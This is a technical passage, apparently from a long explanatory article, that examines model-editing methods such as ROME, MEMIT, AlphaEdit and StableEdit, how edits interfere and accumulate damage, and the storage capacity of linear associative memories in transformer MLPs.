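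Edits to all three matrices in a block can succeed without each matrix storing the facts. For each matrix, gradient descent can find an output that leads the rest of the model to the new object, and the formula can then write that output into the matrix. This explanation is simpler than treating successful edits as a sign of storage, which would imply that each block contains three memories of the same facts, one of them in a matrix that only controls a gate. Sen Sharma and colleagues themselves start from the observation that any linear transformation can count as an associative memory.

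Editing W_o worked better than editing the other matrices, and in tracing it also had the largest role at the subject's last token. But W_o had the largest role at the end of the prompt too, so early recall is less clearly tied to one kind of component in Mamba than in transformers.

As a broader argument for localised recall, Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that predicting text from left to right leads any architecture to recall facts at the end of the subject's name, because that is the first point where recognising the subject is both possible and useful. The similarity between Mamba and transformers gives this hypothesis some support. But the hypothesis is about when and where recall happens, and would hold equally well if W_o were a poor least-squares memory.

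### Removing the key covariance

The key covariance C is the part of ROME's formula that comes from least squares. Without it, ROME makes a plain outer-product edit, so comparing the two versions might seem to test the assumption directly. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on Llama-2 7B by editing up to 100 zsRE facts one after another and then measuring the model's general abilities.

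Leaving out C hurt performance much more, especially on commonsense questions, multilingual questions and programming. Even with C, the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 32.7 before editing to 32.6 after ten edits, 26.8 after twenty and 18.3 after a hundred. Lin and colleagues found that the benefit of C began to fade after about twenty edits.

One would expect C to have this advantage even if W stored no facts, because keeping the layer's outputs for ordinary text close to what they were should protect whatever the model does with those outputs. The programming results fit this explanation well, since writing code depends on much more than looking up the attributes of named subjects.

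The fading benefit is equally weak evidence against the assumption. The disturbances from successive edits add up, and ROME keeps using the same C, which does not account for the facts that earlier edits inserted.

### Edits that work only for the name

ROME's edits have limits that at first seem like evidence that the matrix isn't a memory of facts. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model may still place the tower in Paris when the prompt starts from Paris. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model can still answer French when the prompt identifies her only through one of her films. An edit to "cheese" can also change "cheddar" but leave "fromage" unchanged.

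A linear memory predicts this pattern, because a prompt can't retrieve the new value unless it produces a key similar to the edited one. "Cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing, but the linear memory model doesn't require their keys to be similar.

These failures are evidence against the claim that one ROME edit updates everything the model holds about the tower. Meng and colleagues don't make that claim, and present ROME as a tool for studying storage, not as a practical way to update a model.

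### Keys and values in a toy model

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, examined keys and values in a model trained on invented facts. They made up 2,048 entities and 24 relations, each of which leads from any entity to exactly one other. A two-layer transformer learned these facts from random walks through the resulting graph. Its accuracy on facts from its training data was 94% to 99%, depending on the group of relations.

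Before editing this model, Nishi and colleagues checked whether ROME's premises held in it. Tracing indicated that the first MLP played a larger role than the second. They then projected the first MLP's keys and values onto two dimensions. Facts that had the same answer and came from the same group of relations had similar keys and similar values, while an unrelated fact had a clearly different key and value. They describe this check as qualitative and its result as compatible with the key-value account.

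The similar values add very little evidence, because W is linear. The difference between two outputs is W times the difference between their keys, so nearby keys normally give nearby values. For example, the arbitrary matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 3) returns (2, 1) for the key (1, 0) and (1.89, 1.26) for the nearby key (0.99, 0.09). Replacing W with a random matrix would be a useful control for such a plot.

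If facts about different entities have similar keys because they share an answer, the model must have partly worked out that answer before it multiplies the key by W. That doesn't fit well with a memory in which the key only identifies the subject and W supplies the attribute.

### A test with values from outside the matrix

None of these experiments specifies the values independently of W. A test of the least-squares assumption could do so as follows.

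1. Choose values without using W. One source is a linear readout that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested, which approximates how the later layers get from a subject's vector to the object of one relation. Running it backwards from "Seattle" gives a vector that should lead those layers to answer "Seattle". Adding up such vectors for several relations gives a value for the Space Needle.
2. Collect keys for many subjects and split the subjects into two groups.
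3. Compute the least-squares memory M of the first group's keys and values.
4. For the second group, compare M's outputs with W's actual outputs, after subtracting the average from each.
5. Shuffle the values among similar subjects, for example by giving each landmark another landmark's attributes, and repeat the fit and the comparison.

If the true values predict W's outputs no better than the shuffled ones, the match reflects only what landmarks have in common. If they do better, W's outputs carry information about individual subjects in the form the readout uses. This still wouldn't establish the full assumption, because the keys might already contain the attributes and W might just pass them on.

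If W is a least-squares memory, M should also predict W's outputs better than an outer-product memory of the same pairs does. Once the outside values are on the right scale, the differences between them and W's outputs should be uncorrelated with the keys, as the normal equation requires. If some correlation remains, a different matrix would recall those values with less error, so W isn't their least-squares memory.

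A negative result could come from a poor readout. In 2.8-billion-parameter models, the readout gave the right object more than half the time for only 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia, a transformer. It did badly on relations with many possible answers. The test should therefore use only relations where the readout works. It also needs a positive control, in which the experimenter builds a least-squares memory from the same keys and values and checks that the procedure detects it.

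The number of subjects matters as well. Suppose the keys are random Gaussian vectors with d entries, the values have nothing to do with the keys, and W is a perfect least-squares memory of N pairs, with N larger than d. If the first group contains n of those pairs, and n is comfortably larger than d, the correlation between M's predictions and W's outputs should be about

√((n − d) / N).

CounterFact has about 20,000 subjects. For GPT-2 XL, with d = 6,400, fitting on half of them gives an expected correlation of 0.42 if W stores only the CounterFact subjects, and 0.19 if it stores 100,000 pairs, so a modest correlation could be a good result. If W stored fewer pairs than a key has entries, it could recall every pair exactly and the test might still show no correlation, because the pairs in one group could not be used to predict those in the other.

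The toy model of Nishi and colleagues would be a good place to start, because the experimenter knows every fact the matrix was supposed to store. There are 49,152 facts, one for each combination of the model's 2,048 entities and 24 relations.

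## Measuring interference between stored pairs

Editing the memory to place the Space Needle in Rome also shifts the output for the Eiffel Tower. An editor can calculate this shift beforehand using only the two keys, the key covariance C and the intended change to the Space Needle's output.

### The interference coefficient

ROME adds the matrix r (C⁻¹k_i)ᵀ / (k_iᵀC⁻¹k_i) to W, where k_i is the edited subject's key and r is the change its output needs. Multiplying this matrix by the key of another subject, k_j, gives p(i, j) times r, where

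p(i, j) = (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_j) / (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_i).

Hu, Cao and colleagues derived this coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) to study the effects of editing one model many times. If p is 0.4, subject j's output shifts by 40% of the edit. If p is negative, it shifts in the opposite direction. Yan and colleagues used the same ratio to compare different wordings of one name. A high value is desirable there, but between different subjects it means that an edit to one also changes the output for the other.

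The numerator is the dot product of the two whitened keys, and the denominator is the squared length of i's whitened key, the edited one. So p is the cosine of the angle between the whitened keys, multiplied by the length of j's and divided by the length of i's. Because these lengths can differ, p is asymmetric. The three landmarks are an example, with keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and C summed over all three.

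| Edited subject | Shift in Space Needle | Shift in Eiffel Tower | Shift in Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 1 | 0.37 | −0.29 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Colosseum | −0.35 | 0.59 | 1 |

Editing the value stored for the Eiffel Tower shifts the value retrieved for the Space Needle by 60% as much, while editing the Space Needle's value shifts the Eiffel Tower's by 37% as much. The first edit interferes more because the Eiffel Tower has the shortest key after whitening, so changing its value requires a larger change to the matrix.

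These shifts are exact for the output of the edited layer, because the keys there depend only on earlier layers, which ROME does not change. MEMIT edits several layers, so its early edits also change the keys in later ones. The effect on the model's answers has to be measured, because it depends on the direction of r, how far ahead of the alternatives the right answer was before the edit, and what later layers do with the shifted output.

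In the least-squares memory of the three landmarks, the correct cities lead by small margins. Suppose an edit lowers the Space Needle's Seattle score by 1 and raises its Rome score by 1. The Eiffel Tower's scores for Seattle, Paris and Rome change from (0.30, 0.50, 0.40) to (−0.07, 0.50, 0.77), so the memory now places it in Rome too. The Colosseum's scores change from (−0.24, 0.40, 0.68) to (0.05, 0.40, 0.39), which places it in Paris by a margin of 0.01. An edit to the Space Needle's height would have the same coefficients, but if the model stores heights in other directions, it would not change the city assigned to any landmark.

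### Overlaps in trained models

Hu and colleagues measured p in eleven models: three sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, two sizes of Llama 2, and GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 128 CounterFact facts at random from those that all the models complete correctly. In every layer, they read the key at each subject's last token and estimated C from Wikipedia text. This gives 16,256 coefficients per layer, excluding each fact's coefficient with itself.

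In every layer of every model, most coefficients were close to zero and a few were very large. Hu and colleagues summarised this shape using kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size and was lower in later layers. They concluded that larger models store facts with less overlap.

Kurtosis alone can't support that conclusion, because halving every coefficient would leave the kurtosis unchanged. Their lists of the largest coefficients are better evidence. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest coefficient was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J.

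Whitening accounts for some of the small overlaps. If C is the average of kkᵀ over some text, then the average of p(i, j)² over the keys in that text is 1/s, where s = k_iᵀC⁻¹k_i. The average value of s is the number of entries in a key. For an edited key with average s, the typical overlap with ordinary text is therefore 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in GPT-2 Small, and 1/√16,384, or 0.008, in GPT-J. Overlaps would be small, and smaller in larger models, even if training did nothing to keep facts apart. The peak at zero is therefore weak evidence that models learn to store facts at right angles, which is how Hu and colleagues interpret it. The long tail is more informative, since whitening doesn't produce it.

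The best-known pair in the tail is two Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues say the pair's first-layer overlap is above 0.95 in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but their lists give values from 0.87 to 1.00, depending on the model and the direction. They attribute the overlap to both men being native Russian speakers.

Spelling is a simpler explanation, at least in GPT-J. Each layer of GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Two subjects with the same last token therefore have identical first-layer keys. Seven pairs of facts in GPT-J had a coefficient of 1.00 in both directions. In all seven, the subjects end in the same letters or digits, as with Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, or Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. One pair consists of two facts about the location of the University of Washington.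 The next-largest coefficient, 0.13, was between Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000.

As an example, Hu and colleagues say that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer would also make Bukovsky a French speaker. The coefficient does imply the same shift for both names at that layer, but also for every other name with the same last token. In practice, model editors work in later layers, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name.

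### When overlap is useful

Overlap between keys can be useful. Suppose a matrix has to return "Russian" for a hundred Russian poets. If their keys share a direction, a single association between that direction and "Russian" is enough for all of them. It would also give the right answer for another Russian poet whose language the training text never mentioned. If the keys were at right angles, the matrix would need a hundred separate associations and would return nothing useful for the new poet.

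This kind of sharing becomes interference when an editor gives one poet a different object from the others, as CounterFact edits do with their subjects. The benchmark's neighbouring subjects share the edited subject's old object, so it tests editors where overlap is most likely to have been useful before the edit. Park and colleagues' finding that edits fail without some of the directions shared between subjects also fits this view.

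One could separate the two kinds of overlap by comparing two groups of subjects in the middle layers, those that share an attribute and those that share only a last token. If the overlap is useful, removing the shared direction from the keys should also make the unedited model give fewer correct answers.

### How small overlaps add up

After n edits, the output for an unrelated subject j has shifted by

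p(1, j) r₁ + p(2, j) r₂ + … + p(n, j) r_n.

For an earlier edit, the same sum includes only the edits made after it, so the oldest edits have the most later edits that can damage them. *ManiEdit* (2026) measured this build-up over 500 successive edits that inserted passages of free text. Without a correction for earlier edits, the median update acted about nine times as strongly on the keys of all earlier edits together as on its own keys.

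Hu and colleagues argue that interference grows linearly with the number of edits and that overlap is "the fundamental reason" why long sequences of edits fail. In their experiment, they applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly, and the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them. This shows that damage accumulates, but they didn't vary the overlap, so we can't tell whether it was the cause.

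The growth is linear only if the terms of the sum point in similar directions. If their directions are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the total grows with the square root of n. With GPT-J's typical overlap of 1/128 and edits of equal size, 10,000 edits would then shift the output for ordinary text by √10,000/128, or 0.78 times the size of one edit, compared with 78 times if every term pointed the same way. In the unrelated case, the power of the interference is n/16,384 times that of one edit, which is the ratio of pairs to key entries that Anderson derived in 1972.

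ROME had begun to degrade GPT-J by 32 edits. By the same arithmetic, the shift in ordinary text after 32 edits should be 4% of one edit if the terms are unrelated, and 25% if they all point in the same direction. Subjects' keys probably overlap more with each other than with ordinary text, so neighbouring facts could be damaged sooner. But for general abilities to fail within dozens or hundreds of edits, the edits probably have to be abnormally large or change unusually important directions.

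### Mismatched keys in ROME's code

ROME's released code mixed averaged and unaveraged keys, which caused some abnormally large edits. For some subjects, this brings the divisor in p close to zero, so p becomes very large for nearly all other subjects.

Yang and colleagues found that, in GPT-J, the divisor averaged 0.04 for edits that wrecked the model and 12.78 for ordinary edits. The rest of the formula was 1.6 times as large for the edits that wrecked the model. Together, these averages suggest updates about 500 times the normal size. The worst single edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 49 to 25,909. With consistent keys, the highest perplexity after the same edits was 52.

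Gupta and colleagues independently found the same mistake and tested consistent keys over 5,000 successive CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The columns give the percentage of prompts that passed each test, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of those percentages.

| Keys | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (released code) | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
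| Averaged | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| Unaveraged | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

Consistent keys removed the sudden collapse, so at least some of the failures that others blamed on sequential editing were due to this mistake. The gradual damage remained. With averaged keys, the score for neighbouring subjects was 80.6 when each edit started from a fresh model, 21 points higher than after the sequence of edits. Gupta and colleagues also report that updates still grew as the edits went on and performance on other tasks declined.

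### An outdated covariance

ROME's C doesn't account for the facts that earlier edits inserted, so a natural repair is to add each edited key to it.

In the landmark example, adding an edited key to C reduces later interference with that landmark but increases interference with another. Suppose an editor has changed the Space Needle and now wants to edit the Eiffel Tower. With the old C, the second edit moves the Space Needle by 0.60 of the change and the Colosseum by 0.80. Adding the Space Needle's key to C once more lowers its figure to 0.37 but raises the Colosseum's to 0.98. Adding it nine times gives 0.09 and 1.18. In two dimensions, the update can avoid one landmark only by moving towards the other. Real keys have thousands of entries, so the trade-off is much milder as long as few directions are in use.

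The repair doesn't seem to be enough on its own. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equation for MEMIT in sequential editing that includes the keys of earlier edits. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, MEMIT scored 98.6% on the edited prompts in GPT-J but 65.7% in Llama 3 8B. If those runs used the equation as written, an outdated C can't explain the lower score in Llama 3.

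### Growth of the edited matrix

The edited matrices also grow in norm. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, edited GPT-2 XL with zsRE facts and tracked the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's entries. Over the sequence of edits, this sum rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. In Llama 3 8B, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that the norm of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, while the norms of matrices in other layers stayed the same.

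Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain this growth as a feedback loop. The simplest case is an edit without C to the key (1, 0), which replaces the first column of W with the new value. The squared norm of W, the sum of its squared entries, then changes by the squared length of the new value minus that of the old one. For a key k of any length, the general formula is

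|W_n|² = |W_{n−1}|² + (|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|².

The matrix's norm grows whenever new values are longer than the ones they replace. Liu and colleagues found that new values are usually longer, and that the gap widens as the norm grows. This is probably because the search for a new value starts from the current output, and changing the answer requires a larger adjustment when the running vector is larger. If the gap is proportional to |W|², the norm grows exponentially with the number of edits. For example, if each edit increased the squared norm by 0.1%, the norm would be about 150 times larger after 10,000 edits.

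The norm stops growing exponentially over a long sequence of edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the norm of one GPT-J matrix during 10,000 MEMIT edits. It rose from 106 to 5,590 in the first 2,000 edits and reached 20,947 after the remaining 8,000. Edits can also work despite a large norm. In Fang and colleagues' separate run of 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, nearly all the edits still worked.

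The strongest evidence for the feedback loop is that breaking it prevents the collapse. Liu and colleagues made some trial edits on the original model and measured the typical length of the new values. They then inserted all 20,877 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B one at a time, rescaling each new value to that length. At the end, 98.0% of the edits still worked, compared with 51.0% for MEMIT, which is what guessing would give. The coefficient p contains only keys and C, so rescaling a value doesn't directly change any overlap. The model did not collapse even though the overlaps were still there, which is strong evidence that overlap alone isn't enough to cause collapse.

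### Damage to the strongest directions

Zhang and colleagues propose a different cause. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, scaled by a strength called a singular value. When they rebuilt MLP matrices in Llama 3 8B from only the strongest pieces, which held 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its performance on a set of language-understanding tests. Random changes of a fixed size did much more harm when applied to the strongest input directions than to the weakest.

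They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance was steady for about ten rounds but had almost vanished by the twentieth. Over the same period, the strongest directions of the edited matrix turned until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to the strongest original directions. In Llama 3, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits, whereas plain MEMIT had destroyed nearly all of it by 3,000. REVIVE also kept the norm of the GPT-J matrix at 163 instead of 20,947, so these results don't distinguish the effect of damaging strong directions from the effect of the matrix growing. The two probably occur together, because an update that grows large enough becomes one of the matrix's strongest components.

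### Keeping edits away from other keys

AlphaEdit tries to remove interference at its source by confining updates to directions that the preserved keys don't use. Let K₀ hold those keys as columns. The editor finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keeps the ones whose eigenvalues are close to zero, and builds a matrix P that projects onto them. Replacing an update D with DP gives DPK₀ = 0, so the outputs for the preserved keys stay the same. For a single edit, and ignoring a small term that limits the size of the update, the coefficient becomes

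p(i, j) = (k_iᵀ P k_j) / (k_iᵀ P k_i).

AlphaEdit applies an all-or-nothing version of whitening. Whitening makes updates small in the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, while AlphaEdit blocks updates in those directions and treats all the others alike.

Protecting one stored pair from an edit can leave another exposed to a large change. If an editor protects only the Colosseum, whose key is (0, 1), updates may use only the direction (1, 0). Editing the Eiffel Tower's value then leaves the Colosseum's value unchanged, but changes the Space Needle's value by 1.67 times as much as the Eiffel Tower's. The update has to be larger because the Eiffel Tower's key has a component of only 0.6 in the permitted direction.

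The guarantee is also approximate. Fang and colleagues took 100,000 keys from Wikipedia, far more than the number of entries in each key, so there may be no direction orthogonal to all of them. They therefore treated eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. The guarantee also doesn't cover subjects whose keys differ from the sample. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the success rate on edited prompts was 98.9% with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT, but AlphaEdit still lowered the score for neighbouring subjects from 89.5% to 67.9%.

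Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these success rates, though the edited models often wrote incoherent text. When they extended the sequence to 10,000 edits, success on the edited prompts had fallen to between 48% and 49% by 5,000 edits in all four models they tested. They suggest that the permitted directions had filled up. If so, GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 entries, would be expected to last longer than GPT-2 XL, whose keys have 6,400, but both had failed by 5,000 edits. GPT-J also recovered to 97.8% by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if its permitted directions were already full. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that recovery is real.

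AlphaEdit worked well in Qwen2.5 3B (99.8% after 2,000 edits) but failed in Gemma 2 2B (45.3%). Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the running vector, so a change that is exact at W can have quite a different size and direction after normalisation. Suresh and Hariharan think this is why the method failed there.

In *SUIT*, Park and colleagues limit both factors in the interference, p and r. They reduce p by removing the part of the key that many subjects share. They limit r by allowing the running vector to change in only two directions, one that favours the new answer and one that favours the old. The edit swaps the vector's components in these directions, so components of 1 for the new answer and 5 for the old become 5 and 1. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. In sequences of 1,000 edits, Park and colleagues report much better preservation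 of unedited facts than with AlphaEdit, with no loss in the success of the edits themselves. This suggests that much of the value an unrestricted search finds is unnecessary for the new fact.

### Limiting the size of each change

Editing Anchor Compression changes the value and leaves the keys as they are. Xu and colleagues score each entry of the new value by multiplying it by its gradient, keep the entries with large scores, and retrain only those under a penalty on their size. This preserved over 70% of general abilities in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B across four kinds of task, including summarisation and question answering. Like Liu and colleagues' rescaling, the result implies that smaller values prevent much of the damage even if the keys overlap as much as before.

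The next table compares three remedies with MEMIT on CounterFact in Llama 3 8B. Each pair of rows comes from one study. The first two studies edited in batches of 100, and the third edited one fact at a time. Before editing, the score for neighbouring subjects was about 90 in all three.

| Method | Edits | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
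| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| MEMIT | 20,877 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| Rescaled values | 20,877 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |

All three remedies prevent the edits from failing, but the neighbours still lose 22 to 29 points. Collapse and damage to neighbours therefore look like separate problems. Overlap is a good candidate for the cause of the damage, because neighbouring subjects are the most likely to have similar keys. A direct test would compute the sum of p times r for each neighbour and check whether it predicts which answers change.

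### Half a million edits

The longest sequences of edits come from methods that normalise the changes themselves. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) studies several of these and introduces an improved one, StableEdit. For each fact, StableEdit takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output instead of searching for a new value. This gradient points in the direction that would change the answer fastest. StableEdit subtracts the running average of these gradients and whitens the result. It then fits these changes to the current batch of keys by least squares, with a penalty on the size of the update.

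StableEdit's fitting equation contains neither a covariance from ordinary text nor any keys from earlier edits, yet the method outperformed AlphaEdit and MEMIT, which protect old keys. After 20,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3 8B answered 90.6% of the edited questions correctly with StableEdit, 86.1% with AlphaEdit and 0.1% with MEMIT. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.4% with StableEdit and 0% with the other two.

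Subtracting the average matters because a component shared by all the changes grows in proportion to the number of edits. Suppose each change consists of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 1 in a random direction. After 10,000 edits, the shared parts add up to a vector of length 10,000 and the individual parts to one of about 100. Ma and colleagues found that successive updates in GPT-J were nearly at right angles to each other with normalisation and far from it without. They also found that later edits worked better when other edits had been made before them, whereas steadily accumulating interference would make them work worse. They attribute this to the earlier edits giving the editor a better estimate of the average and the spread.

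One of their experiments is weaker evidence than it first appears. Removing the normalisation from StableEdit cut success on 20,000 edits to Mistral from 78.9% to 39.1%, which they describe as a collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its scores on reworded and unrelated questions were almost the same as those of the model edited without normalisation. Without normalisation, the updates were evidently too small to have any effect.

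The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Ma and colleagues mostly used question-and-answer collections and edited 100 facts at a time. Liu and colleagues inserted CounterFact's false facts into Llama 3 one at a time. In their test, UltraEdit, which StableEdit extends, succeeded on 60.1% of the facts, compared with 98.0% for rescaled values.

Ma and colleagues ran sequences of up to 2 million edits. One used 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of facts from Wikidata. In Llama 3, StableEdit raised accuracy on the edited questions from 24.9% to 72.4%. Accuracy on unrelated questions also rose, from 38.9% to 53.8%, so some of the gain probably comes from learning how such questions are usually answered. A key in Llama 3 8B has only 14,336 entries, so the edited matrices can't return half a million arbitrary values exactly. The model can answer most of the questions only because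 the right answer doesn't require an exact value.

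## Counting how many facts fit, with and without the nonlinearity

One output matrix in GPT-2 XL can return at most 6,400 arbitrary values exactly, because a key has 6,400 entries. If the right value only has to score higher than every other candidate, the same matrix can store hundreds of thousands of key-value pairs.

The two counts differ because each pair takes up much more of the matrix under exact recall. An arbitrary value consists of 1,600 numbers, so 6,400 values use up all 10.24 million entries. Under top-choice recall, the matrix only has to identify one of N candidates, which takes log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for a million candidates.

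*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a limit that applies to any kind of memory. If each parameter holds b bits, a memory with P parameters has 2^(bP) possible settings. There are N^N ways to assign one of N values to each of N keys, and each needs its own setting. So bP must be at least N log₂ N, which means P must grow at least as fast as N log N.

A simple estimate of the number of pairs N that fit sets N ln N equal to the number of matrix entries. For GPT-2 XL's output matrix, this gives about 750,000 pairs, more than a hundred times the limit for exact recall. The estimate assumes that the keys and values are random and that the constant in front of N ln N is one.

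### Signal against noise

When an outer-product memory stores N pairs of random keys and values, all of length 1, the squared length of the interference is on average N/d times that of the wanted value, where d is the number of entries in a key. Anderson gave this ratio in 1972. With 100,000 pairs in GPT-2 XL's matrix, the ratio is about 16, so the interference is about four times as long as the wanted value. Zhong and colleagues derive the same ratio and conclude that a linear memory is reliable only while it holds no more pairs than a key has entries.

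That conclusion is about the average error in the recalled vector. Top-choice recall can still succeed, because the interference points in a roughly random direction in 1,600 dimensions, and only its component along a candidate value affects that candidate's score. This component is typically 4/√1,600, or 0.1. The highest of N random scores is about √(2 ln N) times the typical size, which is 4.8 times for 100,000 candidates. The strongest wrong value therefore scores about 0.5, while the right one scores about 1.

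In general, the strongest wrong score reaches 1 when

number of matrix entries = 2 N ln N.

The logarithm appears because a longer list of candidates makes it likelier that one of them gets an unusually high score by chance.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that outer products can store this many pairs, apart from logarithmic factors. With random keys and values of length 1 and a d × d matrix, the memory very probably recalls all N pairs once d² exceeds N times some power of ln N. They also trained linear memories on increasingly large sets of pairs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and recorded the largest N for each d with at least 99% accuracy. The matrix size needed grew in proportion to N log N.

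The theorem depends on the vectors overlapping. If the keys are all at right angles to each other, and so are the values, at most d pairs fit, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d such directions.

The count for random pairs also assumes that every key has a different value. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can fall to about d when keys share values. If every landmark is in either Seattle or Paris, for example, only the difference between the two cities' scores matters, and it depends on a single combination of the matrix's rows. In GPT-2 XL, that combination has 6,400 adjustable numbers, out of 10.24 million in the matrix. Real facts often share answers, so the count may be far too high for a relation such as an athlete's sport. It may also be too low, because basketball players, like the Russian poets, could share a single association.

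### The exact thresholds

In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that the constant for a square matrix is 2, as the noise argument suggests, when the keys and values are independent Gaussian vectors. As d grows, the probability that some matrix recalls every pair approaches 1 if d² is above 2 N ln N by any fixed percentage, and 0 if it is below by any fixed percentage. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently arrived at the same constant in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using methods from statistical physics.

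The outer-product memory needs a constant of 8, so it holds only about a quarter as many pairs as the best possible matrix. The noise argument above applies to a typical key, but the threshold is for recalling every pair. In an outer-product memory the right values' scores also vary, and among N keys a few will have an unusually low one. The chance that a particular wrong value outscores the right one is about exp(−d²/4N). There are about N² such comparisons, and for the right value to score higher in all of them, d² must exceed 8 N ln N. When the constant is between 2 and 8, the memory recalls nearly every pair but fails on a few.

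Barnfield and colleagues use this to build a better matrix:

1. Reserve a small share of the dimensions.
2. Store every pair by outer products in the remaining dimensions.
3. List the keys whose margins are too small.
4. For each of those keys, add an outer product in the reserved dimensions, scaled to make up the missing margin.

Only a small share of the keys needs repair, so the corrections barely disturb one another.

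They also prove that nothing does better. For key i with right value v_i and wrong value v_j, the margin (v_i − v_j) · W k_i must be positive. When d² is below the threshold, they find positive weights that make the weighted sum of these margins zero for every W, so the margins can't all be positive.

Giorlandino and colleagues found that in matrices trained with cross-entropy, the wrong scores kept a normal distribution, while the right scores clustered just above the highest wrong score. In an outer-product memory, the right scores are spread widely, so their average has to be far higher. At the memory's storage limit, that average is twice the typical value of the highest wrong score.

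When a memory holds many more random keys than a key has entries, the key covariance C is nearly a multiple of the identity. Least squares then does little more than rescale the outer-product matrix, so it should also need a constant of about 8. Cross-entropy training can do better because it mainly adjusts W for pairs that are close to being recalled incorrectly, and allows large errors in the rest. If W were trained on more random pairs than a constant of 8 allows and still recalled them all, the least-squares assumption would be false for that W.

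The next table applies the constants to GPT-2 XL's output matrix. The theorems are for square matrices, so the table replaces d² with the number of entries in the matrix, as in the noise argument.

| Requirement | Pairs that fit |
|---|---|
| Exact recall of arbitrary values | 6,400 |
| Top choice, outer-product memory (constant 8) | about 110,000 |
| Top choice, best possible matrix (constant 2) | about 400,000 |
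| Top choice, simple estimate (constant 1) | about 750,000 |

The thresholds are limits for very large matrices, and capacity approaches them slowly as matrices grow. In both groups' simulations, trained memories held more pairs than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the number of matrix entries needed to store N pairs is closer to N(2 ln N − 3 ln ln N), which fits their simulations well. That would raise the estimated capacity of the best matrix from 400,000 pairs to about 550,000.

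Uneven keys don't change the maximum number of facts that fit. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if the keys are Gaussian but much larger in some directions than in others, a different W can undo the stretching, as long as no direction is missing altogether. But this result assumes noiseless keys. Real models' keys are very uneven, and undoing the stretching also magnifies any noise in the weak directions.

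They also found that a matrix's rank can be reduced substantially with little loss of capacity. Restricting a square matrix to half its full rank lowers N ln N/d² only from 0.50 to 0.46, and restricting it to a quarter lowers it to 0.31. They proved that a matrix restricted in this way can store this many pairs, but whether it could store more is still open.

A layer of a transformer may not need to put the right value first, since other layers add to the same running vector. Barnfield and colleagues therefore studied a weaker goal, in which the right value has to score higher than the average of the top tenth of its competitors, which guarantees it a place in the top tenth. The logarithm then disappears, and N can reach about 0.25 d² with nearly all keys meeting the goal. For GPT-2 XL's matrix, that would be 2.5 million pairs. The layer would only narrow the search, though, since a tenth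 of 2.5 million is 250,000 candidates.

### What the nonlinearity adds

So far the keys have been random vectors with 6,400 entries. In the model, W_in and the nonlinearity compute each key from a running vector with only 1,600 entries.

Without the nonlinearity, W and W_in would multiply into a single matrix with 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns, however wide the hidden layer was. Exact recall would be limited to 1,600 pairs, and the simple estimate for top-choice recall would fall from 750,000 to about 210,000. With the nonlinearity, the hidden vectors can spread out over all 6,400 dimensions.

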